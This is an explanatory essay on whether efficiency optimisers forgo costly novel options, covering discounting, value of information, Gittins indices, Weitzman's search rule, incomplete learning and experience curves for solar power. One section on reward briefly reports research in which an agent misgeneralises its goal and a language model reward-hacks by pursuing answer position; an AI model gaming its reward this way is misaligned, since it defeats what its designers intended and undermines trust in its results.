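# Efficiency, Novelty and Exploration: Would a Pure Optimiser Discard Costly New Paths, and How Could an Objective Value Them?

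## What it means to optimise for efficiency, and what novelty is

Optimising for efficiency means choosing whatever produces a given output with the fewest resources. Economists, computer scientists and organisation researchers have all asked whether a system that does only this would ever choose an untried option that uses more resources, and what it would lose by refusing.

A manufacturer puts a software controller in charge of a production line with one instruction: keep the cost per unit as low as possible. Output is the same every month. The line runs on a process that the plant knows well, at £10 a unit. An engineer suggests another process, which the plant has never run. A month's trial would cost £14 a unit, and only the trial would reveal whether the process then settles at £7 or stays at £14. The engineer puts the chance of £7 at 30 per cent. (The figures are invented.)

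### What the instruction leaves open

The instruction is the controller's *objective*, the quantity it uses to rank its options. *Cost-effectiveness* is output per unit of cost, so when output is fixed, the lowest-cost option is the most cost-effective. An *efficiency optimiser* is a system that picks the most cost-effective option and values nothing else. An option's newness affects its choice only by changing the option's cost.

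The instruction does not specify the period over which to count cost, and the answer to the engineer depends on it. A *myopic* optimiser counts only the next payoff. It compares £14 with £10 and keeps the old process, and it will do the same every month for as long as the plant stands. A *far-sighted* optimiser also counts all later payoffs, usually with a *discount factor*, a number between 0 and 1 by which a payoff is multiplied once for each step it lies in the future. If the factor is γ, a saving of £1 next month counts as γ pounds today, and the same saving in two months counts as γ² pounds.

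The trial costs an extra £4 a unit now. It has a 30 per cent chance of working, in which case it saves £3 a unit every month from then on. Those savings are worth 3γ/(1 − γ) today, where γ is the monthly discount factor. The trial therefore pays when 0.3 × 3γ/(1 − γ) is more than 4, so when γ is above roughly 0.82. The expected saving is £3.60 at a factor of 0.8, so the controller should refuse the trial, but it rises to £8.10 at 0.9, so the controller should go ahead. A monthly factor of 0.82 discounts the future very heavily, since it makes a pound a year from now worth about 9p. A firm that discounted at close to ordinary interest rates would run the trial.

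The new process is worse on average, with an expected cost of £11.90 a unit after the trial. The trial is still worthwhile because the controller can drop the process if it disappoints and keep it if it works. This expected gain from better later choices is the *value of information*. It depends as much on the engineer's 30 per cent estimate of the chance of success as on the discount factor. With γ at 0.9, the trial is no longer worthwhile if the chance of success falls below about 15 per cent. A controller that takes its estimates from the plant's records has no data on a process the plant has never run, so whatever estimate fills that gap determines whether it runs the trial.

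*Exploration* means trying options to learn what they are worth, and *exploitation* means using the best option known so far. Both need time on the same line, so in any given month, more of one means less of the other.

### Why organisations drift towards what they know

The best-known account of this competition comes from James March, an organisation theorist at Stanford. In *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, March (1991) classed search, risk taking, play and discovery as exploration, and refinement, production, execution and efficiency as exploitation. A far-sighted efficiency optimiser will still explore when it calculates that exploring is worthwhile. In March's account, an organisation that only explores spends resources on experiments and ends up with many half-developed ideas and no particular competence. He argues that an organisation that only exploits gets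 stuck in a stable arrangement that is worse than others it could have reached.

March argued that organisations tend to get stuck because the returns to exploration are less certain, further off in time, and often go to a different part of the organisation from the one that explored. Feedback on a refinement of the existing process arrives quickly and clearly, while feedback on basic research may take years and is hard to trace to its source. An organisation that learns from feedback therefore improves faster at exploitation than at exploration. This advantage compounds, because skill at an activity makes success more likely, which encourages more of the activity and so builds more skill. An organisation can become so good at an inferior activity that a superior one, with which it has little experience, never looks worth starting.

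March illustrated part of this with a simulation. Reality in the model consists of 30 facts, each either 1 or −1. Fifty members of an organisation start with random beliefs about them, and the organisation has an official set of beliefs, the "code", which starts blank. In each round, members adopt the code's beliefs with some probability, while the code shifts towards the majority view among members whose beliefs are currently more accurate than the code's. March ran each setting 80 times. Everyone always ended up with the same beliefs, right or wrong, and at that point learning stopped. When members adopted the code's beliefs quickly, the organisation reached this point sooner but with less accurate beliefs, because the code could improve only by drawing on members who still disagreed with it. The code ended up most accurate when it changed quickly and members adopted its beliefs slowly.

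A mixture of fast and slow learners also did better than a uniform group with the same average speed. The slow learners supplied most of the improvement and the fast ones got most of the benefit, so no member had a private reason to learn slowly. March then gave each fact a 2 per cent chance of flipping in each round. Without staff turnover, the code's accuracy rose for a while and then sank to the level of chance. When naive recruits replaced about a tenth of the members each round, accuracy held at a moderate level, although the recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced.

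These results follow from rules that March wrote down, and he did not measure any firms. The scores for final knowledge leave out what an organisation forgoes while its slow learners catch up, so they cannot show how much exploration is right. More important for the factory, the drift he describes occurs in systems that adapt by doing more of whatever has recently worked. March treated rational search, which calculates over all later payoffs, separately. His argument applies to the controller to the extent that the controller learns from its own results instead of planning ahead.

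March also found that competition can favour exploration. Suppose each organisation's result is a random draw and only the best result wins. Against one rival, a higher average always helps. As the number of rivals grows, the spread of possible results matters more, and in the limit the average becomes irrelevant. So a company that must come first has a reason to gamble on an untried process, while a controller that minimises expected cost does not.

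### Four meanings of "new"

The engineer calls the process new, and that could mean several things.

Novelty could mean that the results are *unlike past results*. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), a paper on computer search, defines novelty as the degree to which a solution differs from earlier solutions to the same problem. Someone has to choose how to measure that difference. Two batches of steel, for example, may have nearly the same strength but very different grain. Novelty search, a method that rewards a program for difference alone, depends entirely on the choice of measure.

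The result could also be *unpredicted*. Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre (2013), in *Novelty or Surprise?*, argue that scientists should stop using the two words interchangeably, as they often do. Detecting novelty means checking memory for an earlier encounter, while surprise comes from a mismatch between an expectation and what happens. A familiar thing can therefore be surprising if it turns up unexpectedly. *Surprise Search* illustrates the difference with a card game in which a player watches cards turn over one at a time and guesses the next. If every card so far has been different, the player comes to expect another different one, so a repeat is less novel but more surprising. In the factory, a sudden jump in yield from the old process is surprising but not novel.

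A third possibility is that the plant has *rarely tried* this option. *Novelty is not surprise* (2021), a study of human decisions, defines novelty as how infrequently a state has occurred, regardless of what anyone expected, whereas surprise depends on a model of what should follow from the current state and the chosen action. A pressure setting that the plant has used twice in ten years is novel in this sense even if the engineers can predict its output exactly.

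*An Information-Geometric Approach to Artificial Curiosity* (2025) places novelty and surprise on one continuous scale instead of drawing a sharp line between them. A single parameter determines where a measure falls on that scale. The mathematics may well be right, but a designer still has to set the parameter, and the setting changes what the system does.

In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) had participants click through a network of images in search of goals worth 2, 3 or 4 Swiss francs. Fifty of the 61 images formed a region where most clicks led somewhere random. The researchers arranged the network so that each person kept finding the same goal, whose value differed between people, and then asked them to find a goal four more times. People who had found only 2 francs had a reason to keep looking,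 and they kept returning to the random region without tapering off. Some people who had found 4 francs also went back there, although they knew that nothing better existed.

The researchers then fitted learning models to the clicks of 57 people. A model based on seeking rarely visited images matched the clicks better than models based on seeking surprise or *information gain*, which is how much an observation changes the learner's picture of the world. Information gain runs out once there is nothing left to learn, but a pull towards rarely visited places can last much longer. The researchers present the best-fitting model as a good summary of behaviour and do not claim it is how people think.

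Finally, the process could be *new to the world*. The *Oslo Manual* (2018), the OECD and Eurostat guide to surveying innovation, grades innovations as new to the firm only, new to its market, or new to the world. Managers often cannot tell whether a product is new to the world unless a patent examination has checked. Processes are even harder to judge because firms keep them secret, so the engineer's process may have run for years in a plant abroad. Margaret Boden, who studied creativity in people and machines, similarly distinguishes ideas new to the person who has them from ideas nobody has had before in the National Humanities Center's *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (2010). She also treats newness, surprise and value as separate conditions for creativity. A computer can combine ideas at random indefinitely, but few of the combinations will be valuable.

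### Three reasons to want it

One reason to have the controller try the new process is that the trial informs later choices, which is the value of information again. This reason no longer applies once the plant's operators know the result, whether from their own trial or from one a competitor has published.

Another reason is that using the process *lowers its later cost*, as workers get quicker and suppliers build better parts. Publishing a result is not enough to get these savings, because they come from making the thing, and they can continue long after anyone has learned anything surprising. This reason can hold even when everyone can predict the whole course of the cost.

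Or people may *value novelty for itself*. They may want varied products, or think, like the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky in his discussion of boredom, that a future of endless repetition would lose much of its worth. Novelty then has final value, whereas the other two reasons give it only instrumental value, as a means to something else.

These reasons call for different objectives. If novelty matters only because it brings information or lowers future costs, the plant's objective does not need to mention it. The objective needs to count later costs, with a sensible discount factor and unbiased estimates of what a trial might reveal or how far costs might fall. Adding a reward for newness would then count the same benefit twice. Such a reward makes sense as a substitute when the controller is myopic or cannot do the calculation, and it should fade as information comes in. If people value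 novelty for itself, the objective needs a separate term for it, because even perfect forecasts of cost would leave that value out. The designers must also decide which of the four meanings of novelty the term measures and how much extra cost a unit of it is worth.

### Reward, and what a system learns from it

Many AI systems are trained to increase their *reward* over time, a number they receive as they act. The designer writes the reward, but the trained system can end up pursuing a different goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) separates two causes. In goal misspecification, the reward is a poor proxy for what the designer wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns the wrong goal from its training. For example, an agent that learned to collect a coin that was always in the same place kept heading for that place after researchers moved the coin. *Measuring Reward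 Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) reports a similar result with a language model, which was rewarded for correct answers that were in a fixed position and learned to pursue the position. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 small agents to find coloured shapes in mazes, most of them on one target and then on another. Preferences from the first stage survived the second, even for features that the second target lacked. These are toy mazes, but in principle the same could happen in the factory. A controller trained while the old process was always cheapest might learn to use the old process instead of the cheapest one. Writing novelty into its reward would not guarantee that it learned to seek novelty.

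### The two questions

Discussions of automated research now often raise the worry that an efficiency optimiser discards costly novelty. *What Gets Lost When Science Is Optimised*, an opinion post on a Springer Nature community site, argues that automated laboratories search spaces that people fixed in advance and filter out the anomalies from which new fields have often grown. The post offers no measurements. Part of its complaint is about what a system records, which changing the discount factor cannot fix. A controller that logs temperature but not humidity, for example, cannot detect that a batch made on a humid day was different. The part about the objective can be calculated. With the factory's numbers, a myopic controller always discards the new process, while a far-sighted one keeps or discards it depending on its discount factor and its estimate of the odds.

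The other question is how an objective could give weight to novelty when foresight about cost is missing or insufficient, and what problems this weighting causes.

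## When an efficient optimiser pays to explore, and when it stops

A simpler version of the factory controller's choice has two options. The known option pays 1 in every round. The novel option either pays 3 in every round, with probability p, or pays 0 in every round, and one trial reveals which. The system can return to the known option after a bad trial, and its objective is to maximise the total discounted payoff. Since the factory's output is fixed, a payoff can stand for money saved.

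### How likely success has to be

If the system never tries the novel option, it collects 1 + γ + γ² and so on, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. If it does try, then with probability p it collects 3 in every round from now on, worth 3/(1 − γ). With probability 1 − p it gets nothing this round and goes back to the known option in the next, which is worth γ/(1 − γ). The trial pays when

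3p/(1 − γ) + (1 − p)γ/(1 − γ) > 1/(1 − γ).

Multiplying through by 1 − γ and collecting the terms in p gives

p > (1 − γ)/(3 − γ).

A myopic system (γ = 0) tries the novel option only if p is above 1/3, because only then does the option's average payoff, 3p, exceed 1. The threshold falls to about 4.8 per cent at γ = 0.9 and about 0.5 per cent at γ = 0.99. So a moderately patient system will try something that fails 19 times in 20, purely to get a higher total.

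The threshold is so low because a failure lowers the payoff by 1 only once, while a success raises it by 2 in every round. The present value of those extra payoffs is 20 at γ = 0.9 and 200 at γ = 0.99.

A discount factor also works like a number of remaining rounds. With N rounds left and no discounting, the same calculation gives a threshold of 1/(2N + 1), which matches the first formula when N = 1/(1 − γ). A discount factor of 0.9 is therefore equivalent to ten rounds. If a plant is due to close on a fixed date, an option with a 5 per cent chance of success is worth trying with ten rounds left but not with nine.

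Suppose p is 0.2 and γ is 0.9. In the trial round the novel option yields 0.6 on average, so the system gives up 0.4. From the next round on, it has a 20 per cent chance of an extra 2 per round, which is worth 0.2 × 2 × 0.9/0.1 = 3.6 today. This is the value of information, and subtracting the 0.4 leaves an expected net gain of 3.2. A myopic system counts only the loss of 0.4.

Information has value here only because the system can act on it. If the system had to commit to one option permanently, the novel one would need a chance above 1/3 to be worth choosing, however patient the system was. If the novel option could yield a reward of at most 0.9, a trial would be worthless at any discount factor, because no result could change the system's choice.

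### A score that includes what a trial would teach

Comparing two sums is enough when there is one novel option, but with 50 partly explored options the system would have to compare an enormous number of possible sequences of trials. Mathematicians call this the *multi-armed bandit problem*, after a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and the economist Robin Cowan used it in 1991 to model the choice between competing technologies. For a long time the problem looked hopeless. In his Cambridge lecture *Multi-armed Bandits and the Gittins Index Theorem*, Weber tells of an eminent mathematician who, when asked what he would say if someone had solved it, replied that it was not the kind of problem that could be solved.

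John Gittins solved it in the 1970s. He proved that the system can give each option a score that depends on that option alone, and then always choose the option with the highest score. The score, now called the *Gittins index*, is

G = max over τ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(τ−1) r_(τ−1)] / E[1 + γ + … + γ^(τ−1)].

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the option's payoffs in successive rounds, E is the expected value, and τ is a stopping rule, which determines when to give up on the option using only what the system has observed by then. The top of the fraction is the expected discounted payoff up to that moment, and the bottom is the expected discounted number of rounds. The index is therefore the best average payoff per round that the option can deliver if the system stops at the right time.

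In the example, the best stopping rule is to quit if the trial fails and otherwise continue forever. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, the expected discounted payoff is 0.2 × 30 = 6. A good option runs for the equivalent of ten rounds and a bad one for a single round, so the expected discounted number of rounds is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.8. The index is therefore 6/2.8, or about 2.14, although the option's average payoff is only 0.6. In general, the index is 3p/(1 − γ + γp), and setting this equal to 1 gives the threshold (1 − γ)/(3 − γ) again. The trial reveals whether the option is good, after which the index is 3 if it is and 0 if it isn't.

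Makowski, Piotrowski and Cieśliński (2026), in *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit*, describe the index as the highest price per round worth paying to keep playing. Weber describes it as the known amount a machine would have to pay every round for the system to be indifferent between that machine and the process being valued. If the familiar process in the example yielded 2 instead of 1, the system should still try the novel one.

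The index can favour the less familiar option even when that option has the worse record, though it does not always do so. Weber compares two drugs, with γ at 0.9. The first has worked 2 times out of 5 and the second 6 times out of 13. If every success rate is assumed to be equally likely at the start, the estimated rates are 43 and 47 per cent. Both indices are just above 0.51, but the first drug's is slightly higher, so the next patient should get the first drug. Its success rate is less certain because fewer patients have tried it, which leaves a greater chance that it is much better than estimated. Its advantage comes entirely from counting later patients, with no added reward for novelty.

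### When every look has a price

In the bandit problem the system earns a reward in each round while it learns, but in research a firm often pays to develop several processes and then uses only the best. Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, modelled this as a set of closed boxes. Opening a box costs c and reveals a prize x. The searcher can open boxes in any order and stop at any time, and keeps only the best prize found.

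Weitzman gave each box a cut-off, z, which solves

c = E[max(x − z, 0)].

To see what this means, imagine that the searcher already holds a prize worth z. Opening the box helps only if it contains more than z, and max(x − z, 0) is the size of the improvement. The cut-off is the holding at which the expected improvement exactly covers the cost of looking. Weitzman proved that the searcher should always open the closed box with the highest cut-off, and should stop when the best prize in hand exceeds the cut-offs of all the boxes that remain. For a box that contains a prize R with probability q and is otherwise empty, the equation reduces to z = R − c/q. (Weitzman's full version also allows for delays and discounting.)

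Consider a long shot and a safe box, with two possible costs for opening the long shot:

| Box | Prize | Chance | Opening cost | Average net gain | Cut-off z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long shot | 100 | 0.05 | 2 | 3 | 60 |
| Safe box | 50 | 0.5 | 2 | 23 | 46 |
| Long shot, costlier to open | 100 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 | 20 |

When the long shot costs 2, the searcher should open it first, although on its own it is worth far less than the safe box. If the searcher opens the safe box first and finds 50, the long shot still offers a 5 per cent chance of gaining another 50, which is worth 2.5 and costs 2. The searcher will therefore open the long shot whatever the safe box contains. Opening the long shot first saves the cost of the safe box in the 5 per cent of cases where the long shot pays off. The change in order alone raises the expected total slightly, from 24.75 to 24.85. *Recent Developments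 in Pandora's Box Problem*, a 2023 survey, describes a similar case in which opening the less promising box first gives the searcher more information about what to do next.

At a cost of 4 the order reverses. The searcher opens the safe box first and stops if it contains 50, because the expected gain of 2.5 from opening the long shot no longer justifies the cost. The long shot therefore stays closed half the time. Above a cost of 5 the long shot's cut-off is negative, and a searcher with nothing in hand should leave it closed.

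Weitzman's example compares two technologies, alpha and omega, that could make a product more cheaply. Alpha costs 15 to develop, takes one period and saves either 100 or 55, with equal chances. Omega costs 20, takes two periods and saves 240 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The interest rate is 10 per cent a period. Alpha is cheaper, quicker, less variable and better on average, and developing it alone is worth 55.5, against 19.7 for omega alone. Yet the best plan starts with omega and is worth 56.3, whereas the best plan that starts with alpha is worth 55.9. The cut-off is about 58 for omega and 56 for alpha.

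Omega benefits because only prizes above the cut-off enter the equation, so a box's place in the queue doesn't depend on whether its bad outcomes are mediocre or useless. Spreading out the possible prizes while keeping the same average never lowers the cut-off and can raise it. Weitzman concluded that low-probability, high-payoff projects should be prime candidates for early investigation. Novel options often fit that description, but novelty itself does not raise a box's rank. If every box might contain the same prize, the best order is by chance of success per unit of cost, highest first, so an expensive option that is unlikely to succeed goes last.

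### Looking one step ahead is not enough

A system can account for the value of information and still explore in the wrong order. Scully and Terenin (2025), in *The Gittins Index*, give an example with a prize of 10 already in hand and two closed boxes, each costing 1 to open. The first contains 14 with probability 1/2, the second contains 18 with probability 1/5, and each is otherwise empty. The expected improvement from opening one box, net of cost, is 1 for the first and 0.6 for the second, so a system that plans only one opening ahead starts with the first. But the second box has the higher cut-off, 13 against 12, and starting with it gives a higher expected total, 11.4 against 11.3.

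The gap is only 0.1 here, but Scully and Terenin note that in other cases it can be arbitrarily large. One-step lookahead is a standard method in Bayesian optimisation, a family of techniques for choosing which expensive experiment to run next. It does explore, but it undervalues options that are worthwhile only as part of a longer plan.

Scully and Terenin also show that Weitzman's cut-off is the Gittins index of a closed box. Both results rely on replacing each uncertain option with a certain one of equal worth, and both need strong assumptions. The options must be independent, so that trying one reveals nothing about the others, and an option must stay unchanged while the system works on something else. Scully and Terenin report that when these conditions fail, policies based on the index often still perform well but usually lose their guarantee of optimality. The index is also hard to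 calculate when an option can be in infinitely many states.

The assumption that options are independent is especially awkward for novel ones, because trying the first process of a new kind may reveal a lot about a dozen related processes. Weitzman thought it plausible that a searcher should try such a process earlier than its own reward would justify, but he could not turn this into a simple rule. A system that scores each option separately leaves out what a trial reveals about related ones, so it explores unfamiliar families of options too little.

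Weitzman's rule also fails if the searcher can open only some of the boxes. With a budget for one project, alpha is much better than omega. It may be best to start with a project that yields returns during the search, even if the searcher will eventually drop it, and a tight deadline favours safer projects. A research department with one year and one grant would be right to avoid options that it should try first with ten years and several grants.

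### Optimal learning can settle on the worse option

So far, one trial has been enough to show whether a new path is worth taking. Most trials are noisier, so a far-sighted system has to decide how many failures to accept before abandoning a path.

If the novel option is good, it now gives a reward of 3 in half of all rounds, at random, and nothing in the others. Its average reward is then 1.5, which is higher than the known option's. If it is bad, it never gives a reward. The system starts out believing that the option is equally likely to be good or bad, and a single reward proves that it is good.

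With γ = 0.9, the system should try the novel option as long as it estimates the chance that the option is good at above about 27 per cent. After one round without a payout that chance falls from 50 to 33 per cent, and after two it falls to 20 per cent. A third trial would sacrifice 0.7 in expected payoff for information worth 0.45, so the system returns to the known option. But a good option has a one in four chance of paying nothing in the first two rounds, and in those cases the optimal policy abandons the better option.

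The system will never return to the option it left because, as Weber points out, it receives no more information about that option once it switches to one with a known payoff. The calculation that weighed against a third trial therefore gives the same result every day afterwards.

A more patient system makes this mistake less often. With γ = 0.99, it accepts five failures before giving up and abandons a good option about 3 per cent of the time. This rate stays above zero for any discount factor below 1.

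Economists call this outcome *incomplete learning*. Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, studied a seller who does not know how demand depends on price and chooses from a limited set of prices. He found that even a seller who experiments optimally may never learn which price is best and may permanently charge a worse one. Brezzi and Lai (2000), in *Incomplete Learning from Endogenous Data in Dynamic Allocation*, reached the same conclusion for a general class of bandit problems in which the Gittins index gives the optimal policy, and attributed it to the discounting of future rewards.

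The seller in these models has made no error, because on the available evidence further experiments would cost more than they are worth. Someone who knew the true payoffs would see that a better option was going unused, but the seller could not have identified it without trying every abandoned option. People who complain that efficient systems discard good ideas are sometimes describing this case, which a better optimiser would not prevent.

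Worse still, a myopic seller can get stuck at a price that reveals nothing about demand. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, studied a seller who believes that one of two demand curves is correct. In one of their examples, the chance of a sale at price x is either 1.4 − 0.9x or 0.8 − 0.3x. The curves cross at a price of 1, where both predict a sale half the time, so a seller who charges 1 learns nothing from any number of customers. Myopic sellers will choose that price if they believe the second curve has a two-thirds chance of being right. Sales then never change their belief, so they never change the price. The best price is about 0.78 under the first curve and 1.33 under the second, so they lose about 8 or 6 per cent of the possible revenue, respectively, on every customer from then on.

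Harrison and colleagues report that firms commonly use variants of this myopic policy. They also found a modest remedy, which is to always keep the price some minimum distance from the uninformative one. A seller who does this identifies the true curve exponentially fast. For two adjusted versions of the myopic policy, the total expected loss relative to a seller who knew the curve from the start stayed below a fixed limit, however many customers arrived. Because these simple versions did so well, Harrison and colleagues saw no practical point in solving for the optimal policy. Their result applies to a choice between two known curves, a much easier situation than one where nobody can list the possibilities.

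### Beliefs that rule out the trial

All the thresholds above take p as given. For an untried option, p is a prior, a belief held before any evidence, and a bad prior can do as much damage as a short horizon.

Suppose the novel option has a 20 per cent chance of success but the system estimates 3 per cent. With γ = 0.9 the threshold is 4.8 per cent, so the system skips the trial and never gets the data that would correct its estimate. An overestimate corrects itself, because the system runs the trial, loses 1 and learns whether the option works. If an underestimate prevents the trial, the system loses an advantage worth 20 whenever the option is good, and its records never show the loss. This asymmetry is a reason to lean towards optimism about untried options, and it is partly why designers sometimes add a bonus for novelty.

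*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) examines an extreme case of this problem, a theoretical agent called AIXI. AIXI assigns a probability to every environment a computer program could generate and chooses the actions with the highest expected discounted reward. No real computer could run it, but it serves as a model of ideal rational action under uncertainty. Judged by its own beliefs, it explores exactly the right amount.

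Leike and Hutter's *dogmatic prior* can make an agent follow any computable policy, however foolish. It gives high probability to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy, but gives zero reward for ever after the first departure. Until then, this environment produces the same observations as the normal one, so no evidence can reduce the agent's belief in the penalty. Only a departure would test that belief, and the agent expects a departure to end all reward. It therefore follows the policy as long as the expected future reward stays above a threshold, which Leike and Hutter can set in advance as close to zero as they like. In a bandit problem, such an agent can stay for ever on any option whose expected reward is above zero.

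In the example, the equivalent is a belief that trying the novel option might destroy the known one too. Let h be the probability the system assigns to that outcome. The trial is now worthwhile only when (1 − h)(3p + (1 − p)γ) is more than 1. With p = 0.2 and γ = 0.9, h must be below about 24 per cent. As γ approaches 1, this limit rises only to about 29 per cent, so a system that puts the risk at 30 per cent will refuse at every discount factor. An ordinary failure matters little to a patient system, because it loses one round and then returns to the known option. Patience doesn't reduce the importance of a permanent loss, because a patient system gives more weight to both the future payoffs it would lose and those it would gain.

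The belief may be true. Some experiments do destroy things, and a system that refuses them on good evidence is behaving well. But Leike and Hutter argue that the agent cannot learn from its own experience whether its fear is justified.

Leike and Hutter's result describes a worst case and doesn't show that Bayesian agents typically behave this way. They say the priors they constructed should count as unnatural, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural prior. They also list exceptions. In sequence prediction tasks, an agent that cares only about the next reward is immune to such priors, because threats to its later rewards don't affect its choices. And in environments where an agent can always recover from its mistakes, an agent whose horizon keeps growing eventually learns to act almost optimally.

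Making the agent explore even when its own calculations don't favour it can also break the deadlock. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, a version of the agent that does this. Its average performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, whatever its prior, but to achieve this it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

### Which systems discard novelty

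An efficiency optimiser may reject a costly novel option for different reasons, which call for different responses. Suppose the option has a 20 per cent chance of a reward of 3. A short-sighted system rejects it because the expected immediate reward, 0.6, is less than 1. Its designers can fix that by making it count later rewards. A pessimistic system rejects it because it estimates the chance at 3 per cent, or predicts a possible disaster, and counting later rewards may not help. That system needs outside evidence, such as another plant's results, or a trial that its own estimates do not justify.

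An ideal system with sound estimates and a long view tries this option. But it turns down one with a 4 per cent chance when γ is 0.9, and it gives up on some good options after an unlucky start.

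## How paying for an expensive option can make it cheap

The novel option that was worth either 3 or 0 had a fixed value, and a trial only had to reveal it. The cost of many technologies depends on how much of them people have already made, so a trial measures only the current cost, which further use would lower.

Theodore Wright, an American aeronautical engineer, described this pattern in 1936 from the costs of building aeroplanes. *Wright's law* is

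c = c₀ (z/z₀)^(−α).

Here z is cumulative production (all the units made so far), c is the current unit cost, c₀ and z₀ are the starting values of c and z, and α is the *experience exponent*. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the cost by 2^(−α), so the cost falls by a fixed percentage, called the *learning rate*. A graph of this pattern is an *experience curve*. In *Wright meets Markowitz*, a study of how to divide production between competing technologies, Way, Lafond and colleagues (2018) cite a survey in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5 and 40 per cent. Minerals and fossil fuels mostly have a rate near zero.

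Costs fall fastest for a young technology because it takes fewer units to double its total output. A firm that has made a thousand units needs another thousand to get the next cost reduction, compared with another million for a firm that has made a million.

These savings come from use rather than information, so a short trial can mislead. If a technology costs four times as much as its rival and has a learning rate of 26 per cent, it will still cost almost three times as much after a trial that doubles its cumulative production.

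### Solar modules

The figure of 26 per cent comes from solar modules, or panels. In the 2026 edition of their annual roadmap, companies and research institutes in the industry estimate that module prices fell by 26.0 per cent with each doubling of cumulative shipments between 1976 and 2025. TaiyangNews' *ITRPV Sees PV Shipments Stabilize At 706 GW In 2025*, which reports the roadmap's figures, gives an average price of $0.09 per watt for 2025.

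Over 2006–2025, the rate was 40.8 per cent. Since one series can give such different rates, a learning rate should not be treated as a constant. Part of the gap may come from measuring prices instead of costs, because overcapacity can lower prices even when manufacturers have not learned to make panels more cheaply. PV Tech's *ITRPV 2026* (2026) attributes the steep price falls of 2023 and 2024 to overcapacity and intense competition, and the slight recovery in 2025 mainly to Chinese market reforms that froze new factory building. By the end of 2025, the world's factories could make about 1,460 gigawatts of modules a year, and they had shipped 706 gigawatts that year.

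Module prices also leave out installation. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025), a widely used series that splices together three sources, covers only the panel. But *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (Baumgärtner and Farmer, 2026) assembled about 20,000 data points on solar and wind costs and found that the module and the rest of a solar installation had each become cheaper by about 12 per cent a year.

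In 1980 a unit of solar capacity cost more than ten times as much as a unit of wind capacity, and according to Baumgärtner and Farmer it now costs slightly less. An optimiser that compared current costs in 1980 would have chosen wind. That choice would still have looked reasonable in 2025, because turbines run for more hours than panels do and so produce cheaper electricity. The International Renewable Energy Agency's annual survey, *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, puts the cost of electricity from new plants at $33 per megawatt-hour for onshore wind and $44 for solar. The case for solar rests on the trend in costs. Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast about $8 for solar in 2050, or $12 to $15 if deployment slows as they expect, against $43 for wind.

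### Does use cause the fall?

A smooth experience curve is weak evidence that use lowers cost. Suppose a technology gets cheaper by m per cent a year for reasons unrelated to its production, such as advances in chemistry elsewhere, while its cumulative production, z, grows by g per cent a year. For small growth rates, combining the two trends to eliminate time makes cost roughly proportional to z^(−m/g). The data will follow Wright's law almost perfectly even though use has had no effect on cost.

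According to *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), Devendra Sahal was the first to point this out, in 1979. The rival account, in which cost falls exponentially with time, generalises Moore's law. Forecasters have tested both laws on about 60 technologies, and both gave better forecasts than several alternatives. But Baumgärtner and Farmer report that production has grown roughly exponentially in all the data sets studied so far, so the two laws predict nearly the same thing. To tell them apart, forecasters would need data from a technology whose output grows unevenly.

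High output can lower costs, but low costs also raise output, because people buy more of a product when it gets cheaper. *Limits to green growth and the dynamics of innovation* (2019) describes a model by the economist William Nordhaus that includes this effect. Larger factories may explain another part of the fall in costs. Their savings depend on how much a firm makes now and could disappear if output shrank, whereas savings from experience depend on everything it has ever made. Changes in the product also make cost trends harder to interpret. The cost of Ford's Model T followed Wright's law well, according to *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (2010), but costs later rose because Ford moved on to better cars.

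The Second World War came close to an experiment on whether production lowers costs. Governments ordered aircraft, ships and munitions because of the war, not because prices had fallen, so falling prices can explain little of the rise in output. Output also did not rise steadily over time, which makes it possible to separate the effect of experience from that of outside technical progress. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) did this with a very large collection of wartime data in *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?* and found that the two mattered in roughly similar proportions. Wartime factories are an unusual sample, and the average may not hold for solar panels or any other single product. Still, this is much better evidence than a fitted curve, and it implies that use does lower cost, by perhaps half as much as the curve suggests.

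### Buying down the curve

Suppose an incumbent technology costs 1 per unit and has stopped improving. A challenger costs 4 per unit, and its cost falls by 26 per cent with each doubling of cumulative output, so α is about 0.434. Its makers have produced one unit so far, where a unit could be a thousand panels or a gigawatt.

The challenger matches the incumbent when z^0.434 = 4, at a cumulative production of about 24 units, or 4.6 doublings. Up to that point every unit costs more than the incumbent would have. The extra spending is the area between the two cost curves,

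∫ (4z^(−0.434) − 1) dz, from z = 1 to z = 24.3,

which comes to about 12.6, or 12.6 times the price of one unit from the incumbent. After parity each unit saves money, and the savings have repaid the extra spending when cumulative production reaches about 75 units.

| Cumulative production | Challenger's unit cost | Extra spending so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 2.19 | 5.4 |
| 16 | 1.20 | 11.9 |
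| 24 | 1.01 | 12.6 |
| 64 | 0.66 | 4.3 |
| 75 | 0.61 | 0.2 |
| 128 | 0.49 | −24.1 |

A myopic optimiser compares 4 with 1 and never starts. A far-sighted one may also refuse if it discounts future savings, which the table does not do. Suppose buyers need 5 units a year indefinitely. The new technology then reaches parity in the fifth year, and buyers recover their extra spending after about 15 years. With discounting, the switch is worthwhile only if the annual discount factor is above roughly 0.91, which corresponds to an interest rate just under 10 per cent. If buyers need only 1 unit a year, the factor has to be above 0.98, a rate below 1.9 per cent. A planner who discounts at 5 per cent should therefore switch in the larger market and stay with the incumbent in the smaller one, although the technologies are identical. If the market will close after 50 more units, switching is not worthwhile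 at any discount rate, because buyers would still be 8.3 short of recovering their extra spending.

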